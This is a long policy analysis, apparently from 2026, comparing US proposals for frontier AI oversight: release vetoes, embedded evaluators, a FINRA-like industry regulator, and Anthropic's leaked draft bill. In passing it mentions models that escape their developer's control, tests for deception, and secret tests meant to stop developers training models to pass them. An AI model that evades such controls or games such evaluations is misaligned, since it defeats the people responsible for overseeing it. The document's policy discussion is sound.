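Meta objects to a fixed review before release. In Meta's August statement, *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that innovations spread within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead. He also considers wide access a form of protection, because defenders will use an AI that can find software flaws to repair their systems, while a few people with exclusive access could use it to attack everyone else.

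Meta accepts some government scrutiny. It would have developers share intermediate versions of a model with the government during training, and send technical staff to help secure critical systems. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review each release against them. Zuckerberg accepts that more time for safety may be worthwhile when American companies have a lead of more than a few months, but government officials would have no power to make Meta delay a release.

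The argument for wide access is strongest for software, where defenders can use the same model to write a patch, though a hospital may take months to install it. The argument is weaker for biology, where Zuckerberg admits that there is little precedent to go on. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, which is risky because the first example could be an epidemic.

In late September the White House and AI companies reached an accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

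### Amodei's November essay and the bills in Congress

When Anthropic published its June plan, it went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. By the end of November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier of AI".

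The biggest change is that the government would act earlier. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a training run, an internal use, or a commercial release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep these decisions from being arbitrary or secretive.

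The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. An agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and the group expects a delay of about two weeks if the company keeps to it.

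This extension to internal use would close the gap left by duties that apply only to providers that release models to the public. Unlike an aircraft in a hangar, a powerful model can be dangerous long before its release, because the company can use it for its own research or thieves can steal it. A rule that covers only release could also encourage a company to keep its best model to itself. Zuckerberg calls that the most dangerous scenario, though Meta's answer is to release models widely.

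Some members of Congress have moved closer to Amodei's position. A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators drafted a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies, but that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

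Hashim and colleagues compare three further proposals made by early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, which includes a licence, and the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, would both leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would do so only after 18 months.

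### A dangerous finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March an outside evaluator reports that the model guided people with no biology training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. A filter meant to prevent this failed in one attempt out of 20. The developer disputes the report and promises a better filter by launch day.

| Design | Who can stop the launch | When | On what proof | If nobody acts by 15 March |
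|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The agency, by withholding approval | Until it approves the model | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |
| Evaluation without a veto | Only the developer | Until launch | None | The model goes out |
| Conditional prohibition | The agency | Once a condition in the law holds | The evaluator's finding of significant risk despite the safeguards | The model goes out |
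| Court-ordered halt | A judge, if the agency sues | When the judge rules | Evidence that satisfies the court | The model goes out |

With a licence, the developer would have to show that the new filter works, and the launch would probably slip by some weeks. If the evaluator was wrong, customers would have waited for nothing. But a licence gives some protection when the testers have found nothing yet and the agency only suspects that they have not looked hard enough.

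Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could still release the model on 15 March even if CAISI confirmed the finding and recommended a delay. The developer would have to publish the finding and defend its decision, which could drive away customers and count against it in a later lawsuit. The ban on government use would not apply, because it covers only models that have not been evaluated, not those that did badly in an evaluation. Publicity would probably restrain a company with a reputation to protect more than one that was short of money and falling behind. Publishing the finding could also help criminals choose which model to try.

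Under a conditional prohibition, much would depend on how the evaluator worded its report. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm with the current filter, the agency could forbid the launch at once, as long as the law covered models not yet in use. The evaluator would then have to test the new filter, because the condition takes safeguards into account. If the evaluator said only that the results were worrying and that the work needed another month, the agency might instead rely on the third violation on Anthropic's list, too little time.

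If the agency needed a court order to halt a release, it would have to file its case within days. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order quickly, sometimes without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension for good cause. For a longer halt, the agency would generally have to show that it was likely to win and that irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The judge would have to weigh competing expert views of a filter. The provisional orders Anthropic proposes would let the agency stop the launch first and argue in court afterwards.

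Under the June executive order, no official could stop the model's release. The model might not qualify for the voluntary review, because the classified test covers hacking but not biology. At Meta, the directors could refuse to release the model if it failed the company's own criteria.

For a finding like this one, a conditional prohibition that takes effect immediately and goes quickly to a judge seems the best of these arrangements. It needs only evidence that testers can already produce, and a mistaken prohibition would last only a few weeks. It gives much less protection against dangers that nobody has found.

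### Delay, political misuse and too few evaluators

The objection about delay has some force, since a month matters to developers. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described Anthropic's six-week postponement as very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that delayed every American developer equally would leave their order unchanged but help their foreign rivals. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's reply, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

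Much of the delay is also avoidable. If officials received early versions during training, as Meta proposes, they could prepare their tests and would need less time at the end. They would still need to do a final check, because the last stages of training can change both a model's abilities and its willingness to refuse. OpenAI's deadline puts a firm limit on the wait, but a government that dislikes testing could easily let models go out untested by keeping CAISI short of staff.

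Political misuse is harder to prevent. An official who can block a model can also punish a company for its politics or favour its competitor. Amodei wants explicit protection against favouritism. A licence is especially open to abuse because the agency can hurt a company by delaying its decision, without giving a reason that a court could examine. Anthropic's list of violations requires the agency to give a reason, but an official still decides whether an evaluator was "sufficiently" qualified or had enough time. A hostile agency could use those clauses against a company whose model was harmless. The company could then argue in court that the agency had broken the requirement to treat equally capable models alike.

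Lifland accepts the power to block releases, despite what he calls many huge problems, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Mowshowitz similarly argues that liability alone is not enough because companies' incentives do not match the public's, though he and Amodei both want to keep lawsuits as a second line of defence.

The shortage of evaluators affects every design, and Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Under a licence, developers would have to wait for an evaluator. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer could be in breach because nobody qualified was free to examine its models. It helps that there are few companies, but evaluating each one requires people who understand both language models and either virology or computer security, and the developers want to hire the same people.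 Both companies therefore want public money for new evaluation organisations.

An evaluator whose few possible customers are the companies it judges also has a financial reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in them. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund financed by the industry and requiring their staff to wait before taking jobs at the developers.

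## Regulators funded by industry and supervised by government

Anthropic's idea of paying evaluators from a common industry fund resembles how the United States oversees stockbrokers through FINRA, which brokerage firms fund. In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and officials at the US Treasury proposed something similar for frontier AI. By September, three developers were planning a version without government supervision.

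### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join FINRA. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* puts FINRA's membership at more than 3,200 firms. An applicant must show that it has enough capital and will supervise its brokers, who have to pass exams. Fees rise with a firm's revenue, staff and trading.

FINRA's staff draft its rules, and its board votes on them. One rule, for example, allows brokers to recommend only investments that suit the customer. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. New rules then go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which invites public comments and normally has 45 days to decide, though it can extend this to about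 eight months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners inspect each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest firms every year. Most firms caught breaking a rule agree to a settlement. If a firm doesn't settle, a FINRA panel decides the case, and the firm can appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine until then, partly for giving customers false information. FINRA can also expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business as a broker.

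### Clubs, self-regulatory organisations and agencies

People use the word "self-regulation" both for FINRA and for associations that a company can leave whenever it likes.

| | Voluntary industry body | Self-regulatory organisation | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA | SEC |
| Must companies take part? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who writes the rules? | The members | The organisation, with an agency's approval | The agency |
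| Who pays? | The members, if they choose | The members, through compulsory fees | Congress sets the budget |
| What if a company refuses to comply? | It can leave | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Fines, lawsuits or loss of registration |

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading developers who work together on safety. Lawfare notes that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside it.

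Google's list of precedents includes the American Medical Association alongside FINRA, but doctors can practise without joining the association because state medical boards license them. An AI body like the association could only advise developers that chose to join.

### Google's proposal

Google calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Independent directors and industry representatives would both sit on its board, in a proportion Google does not specify. Industry would fund the FARO, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Staff would earn market salaries and could hold security clearances.

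A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, which at first would mean one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Each member would publish a safety framework that set out levels of risk, the safeguards for each level, protection against theft of the model and a plan for serious incidents. There would be two checks on whether it kept to this framework:

- Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing.
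- Once a year, an independent auditor would do a "procedural" audit. The auditor would see a predefined set of documents, the developer could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence.

Audits of the models themselves would come later, after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

For the first years, then, nobody outside the company would have to judge whether a model was safe. In the previous section's example, a model's filter against instructions for making a virus failed in one attempt out of 20. If the developer's framework allowed that rate, the developer could truthfully attest that it had followed the framework and could launch on time.

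Google also names no penalty for refusing to join or failing an audit. Its paper describes such bodies as enforcing binding rules, but Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published a personal plan on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It also follows FINRA's example and relies mostly on industry money, but its standards body would test the AI models themselves. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board.

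The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, not by training computation. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the voluntary review would become a licensing system, and a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to have its own secret tests, so that companies cannot train a model to do well on them. The rules could also apply to foreign and openly released models, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

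The body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) mentions this power in its first sentence. FINRA has no comparable role. Competitors who agree to delay their products normally risk breaking antitrust law, so Congress would probably have to grant an exemption, which Thomas also recommends.

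### The Trump administration's response

Three days after Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan left open how to fund the regulator and what tests it would use.

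The administration had a practical reason to consider the idea. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June and then pressed OpenAI to change a model before release. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately considered a completely hands-off policy untenable. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan.

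Opponents pointed to China. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, blamed the success of a new Chinese model on America "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had objected, and that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

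Trump rejected new controls more broadly in September. He dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He did not answer in either remark the argument that officials were already restricting models without published rules.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) draws a stronger argument against an AI agency from Trump's post than the one Trump made. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the president can dismiss the heads of nearly every federal agency at will, except the Federal Reserve. Gadinis argues that a new AI agency would therefore enforce whatever the current president wanted.

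The Washington Examiner reported that in October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. This is presumably the task force that set the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors. A president can set up such a group quickly, but only Congress can give it the power to fine a developer or make membership of a private regulator compulsory.

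### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The developers started work on the body without the government. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

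SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors, and turn developers' earlier safety promises into specific practices. Its planners disagree about whether it should also test models. Some doubt CAISI has the resources to do all the testing, but they have not decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta and many open-source developers, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another such body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create these bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

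SAFA's tasks may resemble FINRA's, but without a law or a supervising agency it would be a voluntary industry body like the Forum. A developer that disliked a finding could ignore it or leave. SAFA could still be useful, because auditors hired to meet the December deadline need a common standard to check against, and three of the strongest developers could write one faster than Congress. But they would be setting their own standard, and a company that wanted to take more risks would not have to join.

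### The case for an industry-funded regulator

Supporters of a supervised private regulator rely on four premises:

1. Testing frontier models takes engineers who earn about $1 million a year, by Thomas's estimate, and the US government cannot pay that much.
2. Models change within months, while an agency may take years to write a rule.
3. Developers know more about their models than officials do.
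4. A private body can pay market salaries, revise its tests quickly and use the developers' knowledge, while a government agency keeps the final say.

Therefore, they conclude, industry should pay for the regulator and help to write its rules, and a government agency should supervise it.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages by exempting it from civil-service pay rules and the usual rule-making procedures, and by funding it through a levy on industry. But Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these features, whereas it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations in finance and energy. This argument is about what Congress will pass, and it is convincing on salaries, since few senators seem likely to vote to pay hundreds of civil servants $1 million each.

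The argument from speed is weaker, because a supervising agency has to approve the rules, and its role tends to grow. An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how this happened in finance. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably unused. In 1975, after gaps in the exchanges' supervision became clear, Congress required SEC approval or review for more of their rules and penalties. An AI regulator could still revise its technical tests quickly if the agency approved only the general rules and left the details to the regulator's staff.

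Developers' engineers have valuable knowledge of how models fail, but they also know which tests their own company's model would fail. Thomas expects rivalry to help, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and some company will usually want it enforced. That seems right for a rule such as one on securing data centres, where one company may already have spent the money. Rivalry does not help with a waiting period before every release, because it would delay all members and they would all like to shorten it.

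*Trump v. Slaughter* has added an argument about independence. The president could not dismiss the private regulator's board, and Thomas would give its members staggered terms of more than four years. The board could therefore refuse if the White House wanted a rule weakened. But the president would control the supervising agency, which could reject any new rule, so the board would be better able to keep existing rules than to make stricter ones.

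### Who writes the standard and who pays the auditor

Under Google's plan, auditors would at first judge each developer against a standard the developer had written itself. Suppose one company promised to hold back any model that helped with a biological weapon in at least 5% of tests, and another set its limit at 50%. If each had a model that helped in 30% of tests, the first company would have to hold its model back while the second could release its own, and both could pass their audits. The first company would lose sales because it had made the stricter promise.

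A procedural audit can find broken promises, missing records and skipped tests, but it cannot show that a test was any good. There is a reasonable case for starting with such audits, because nobody has agreed on better tests. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also recommends that the new body certify processes and continuous monitoring at first. A certificate for one version of a model would soon be out of date. But if auditors can see only standard documents and publish nothing, outsiders have little reason to trust the result. The evaluators in Anthropic's plan would have access to the models and publish their reviews.

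Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage investments paid these agencies to rate them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. FINRA's members cannot switch regulators in this way. The comparison therefore fits the auditors in Google's proposal better than the FARO, because each developer would hire its own auditor.

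FINRA's large membership gives it some protection that an AI regulator would lack. If all 3,200 firms paid equally, each would supply about 0.03% of the membership fees. An AI regulator funded equally by five developers would get 20% of its fees from each, so any one of them could threaten a large part of the budget by withholding its payment. Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and members would elect the industry governors instead of getting one seat each.

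Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority on the board is enough, since governors who start out independent can develop conflicts of interest. They would divide the work between separately funded organisations. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw one or the other. The authors also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, clear rules for classified findings before any arise, and limits on evaluators moving to jobs at the developers.

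Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws a stricter lesson from finance. Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, allows self-regulatory organisations only a narrow role and warns against locking in a system that serves a few established companies and their investors. Bernard Madoff's fraud illustrates part of the problem. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage for years, but he ran the fraud through an investment-advice business over which FINRA had little authority. An AI regulator that covered only released models could similarly miss what a developer did with a model internally. Government oversight doesn't guarantee detection either, since the SEC had authority over Madoff's advice business and also missed the fraud.

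Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have a government regulator set the standards, with advice from industry, officials and independent researchers. The standards could never be lowered, which would protect them from an administration friendlier to industry but might also preserve mistakes.

The critics have the better argument about the content of the standard. Developers should explain what is technically possible, but people whose income does not depend on a launch should decide how much risk the public bears. Industry funding is less of a problem, as long as the law sets the levy and no company can choose its own auditor.

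### The constitutional question

US courts let private organisations help regulate an industry as long as public officials stay in charge. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give the government's power to compel people to a private body that no official controls. *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (Harvard Law Review, 2024) said the doctrine had been practically dead before the brokerage Alpine Securities used it against FINRA, a private regulator.

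FINRA had tried to expel Alpine through an expedited procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for Alpine to seek review had run out. FINRA could continue the proceeding in the meantime. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional.

A second objection concerns appointments. The Constitution requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint the most senior officials who exercise executive power. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA enforces federal law through people who were not appointed this way. FINRA's defenders can answer that firms accept its authority when they apply to join. *Between Contract and Command* (2026) gives this argument some weight, but proposes that the SEC or a federal court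 decide the most severe cases, including expulsions, afresh. An AI developer would hardly be consenting if it had to join before it could sell its main product.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, applies these doubts to AI in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He accepts much of the case for private experts, agreeing that the government has too few experts, that its procedures are slow or arbitrary, and that other countries might accept an independent body's evaluations more readily than the US government's. But he calls the argument incomplete because its supporters may overlook the constitutional limits on self-regulation and how often it has failed.

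The Cato essay explains that the two problems are hard to solve together because a private body with little supervision may hold public power unlawfully, while more supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that its supporters wanted to avoid. Courts can force lawmakers to add supervision, as happened in horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport. An appeals court struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules, and Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

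Cato proposes letting private bodies write tests and carry out audits, but allowing only a government agency to impose a penalty or block a model. Alternatively, private bodies could make those decisions too, but the decisions would take effect only after a prompt and independent review by the agency. Thomas arrives at a similar division, with the supervising agency handling suspensions and large fines. If an evaluator found a serious danger two weeks before a launch, the private body could report it the same day and the agency could block the model. This arrangement has a good chance of surviving in court, and it would cause little delay if the agency had its own experts.

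Cato would also replace the single regulator with several small ones, such as one for cyber risks and one for biological risks, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. CAISI would set common minimum standards. However, the regulators would compete for the same few specialists, and none would be clearly responsible for a model that escaped its developer's control.

### What would make such a body more than voluntary

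A private AI regulator would need four things from Congress to be more than a voluntary association. Developers of frontier models would have to join. They would have to pay a levy and open their models to examiners, even after an unwelcome finding. A government agency would have to approve the regulator's rules and be able to change them. A developer that refused to comply would have to lose something essential. Thomas suggests barring cloud companies from offering foreign models that the regulator has not certified, and the same rule could apply to domestic models.

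Gadinis's alternative to an agency also needs some compulsion. Gadinis points to international accounting standards, which began in 1973 with what was effectively a club of professional bodies. The SEC refused to recognise the club's rules until the club changed, and in 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry that paid for it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, and companies follow them largely for that reason. The model therefore protects the content of the rules from politicians but still depends on governments to enforce them.

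FINRA's history suggests that membership in an industry-funded regulator can become compulsory in stages. Its predecessor dates from the 1930s, but the Washington Examiner notes that membership became generally compulsory only in 1983. Until then, the law let members deny non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, so firms had a strong reason to join.

The government could create a similar incentive for AI before Congress acts. Thomas proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims. CAISI would approve their testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them. That would pressure developers that want government contracts, but it would do much less to restrain those that sell mainly to consumers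 or give their models away.

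## Why developers ask to be regulated

Several of the companies that would have to obey an AI regulator, and help pay for it, are asking Congress to create one. Critics often see this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator's rules or decisions come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. But companies can profit from regulation in different ways, and evidence that they profit in one way doesn't always show that they profit in another.

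### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though nearly everyone who writes about capture now cites it.

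Stigler's argument starts from the government's power to compel people, which an industry can use to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products or fix prices. Established firms often prefer limits on entry to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidies. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Firms organise to get such rules because they gain a lot from them, while each voter loses little from any one rule and has little reason to study it or object.

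The evidence in Stigler's article is thin. He found that in the early 1930s American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway hauls were short, and trucks competed with railways mainly on short hauls. Carrigan and Coglianese answer that states with long hauls may simply have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. The theory also fits poorly with the deregulation of American airlines and trucking a few years after the article, and with environmental laws that industry fought.

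Stigler thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the largest firms do not always win. His example was the American quotas for imported oil in 1959, which gave the smallest refineries a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest 3.8%. Legislators who like start-ups may similarly spare them from AI rules, whatever the largest developers want.

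### Three separate charges

Developers may seek rules that burden their rivals. A proposal is evidence of this motive if it requires something the company already does and competitors would find expensive, or if it exempts existing models but not new ones. The motive is less likely if the duties fall mainly on the company itself, or if the company kept supporting a bill after legislators made it more costly for large developers.

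Developers may also shape a regulator once it exists. The best evidence of this would be a record of mild penalties, rules in the companies' own wording, and officials who leave for jobs at the firms they examined. Large fines and rules adopted over the companies' objections would be evidence against it. No American AI regulator has a record to judge yet, so for now the evidence has to come from the influence that a proposal would give developers, for example by letting them choose their own auditors.

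Developers may also want to delay regulation that would affect them sooner. A company with this motive would praise a future federal or international agency while opposing a state bill that could bind it next year. Supporting the state bill would be evidence against this motive, as would being willing to leave state laws in place until Congress passed something stronger. Opposition to a single bill is weak evidence of the motive, since the bill may be a bad one.

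### What six companies have asked for

In their comparison of company positions, Pielemeier and colleagues still use Microsoft's 2023 plan and omit IBM, so the table gives only IBM's earlier position.

| Company | Position in 2023 | Position in 2026 | Body wanted | Power to block a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for very capable models | Mandatory testing before release | A permanent CAISI | No | Congress; developers pay for audits |
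| Anthropic | Testing and audits, more money for NIST | Mandatory outside evaluation | A federal agency | Yes, perhaps only through a court | Developers, a common fund or government |
| Google | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST | Self-certification and audits | An industry organisation under government supervision | No, though Hassabis's own plan has one | Industry |
| Microsoft | Licences for models and data centres | The 2023 plan | A licensing agency | Yes | Not specified |
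| Meta | Open release of models | Voluntary cooperation during training | None | No | No new body to fund |
| IBM | Rules for uses, no licences | – | None | No | No new body to fund |

OpenAI's position has weakened most. In 2023 Altman wanted licences for future models much more powerful than those of the time. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI, and a year later OpenAI asked for tests without a veto over release. The company asked for licences when no existing model would have needed one, and dropped the request as more powerful models arrived. This fits the charge of preferring distant regulation, although OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody has yet developed tests good enough to support a licence. Altman does still want a distant body, and Axios reports that in 2026 he proposed a US-led international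 forum, modelled on the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies.

Google went from opposing a new agency to proposing a new organisation. Anthropic, at least in public, has asked for increasingly strong oversight powers.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

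Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

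Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

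| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | An agency, or a court if the agency sues | Only a court, if the Commerce Department sues |
| Grounds for blocking | Any of four violations, including a missing or poor evaluation | An imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards and perhaps licences | Evaluators certify themselves |
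| Evaluators' pay | Government money or a pooled fund encouraged | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Later changes | An agency could update the guidance | Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

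Two of the limits, court enforcement and a ban on the agency acting on its own assessment of risk, were already among the optional safeguards Anthropic listed in June. The framework also recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is where the figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from.

But the draft went further than those options by making an imminent catastrophe a condition for any block, whereas the framework had made it a reason for a court to move faster. A skipped evaluation or an unqualified evaluator would no longer be enough to justify one. If a filter against instructions for making a virus failed once in 20 attempts, Commerce would have to convince a judge, before anyone had used the model, that mass casualties were imminent.

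The framework offered legislators stronger and weaker options to combine. The draft mostly used the weaker ones but still overrode state laws, so the spokesperson's description of the bill as simply the June proposals is hard to accept.

Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, although it had better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Overriding state laws matters more when the federal law is weak and no agency can strengthen it. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) had made a similar point in July about a House draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but harmful on balance because it would have displaced so many state laws. He expected the self-certified auditors in Anthropic's draft to compete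 by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his answer, with objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. He conceded less on blocking, writing that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that nobody ever used the power.

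Cimino compared the procedure to urgent cases in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that a judge in those cases can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer, and that an AI disaster may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down before arguing about it.

Amodei distanced himself from the text on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that he had not read it and that the team had gone beyond its task and written the section on state laws too broadly. He maintained that the company's position had not changed. His November essay supports that claim, since in it he asks for power over training runs and internal use as well as releases. But congressional staff work from bill text, and in the text they had for at least some weeks, Anthropic asked for much less than Amodei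 did.

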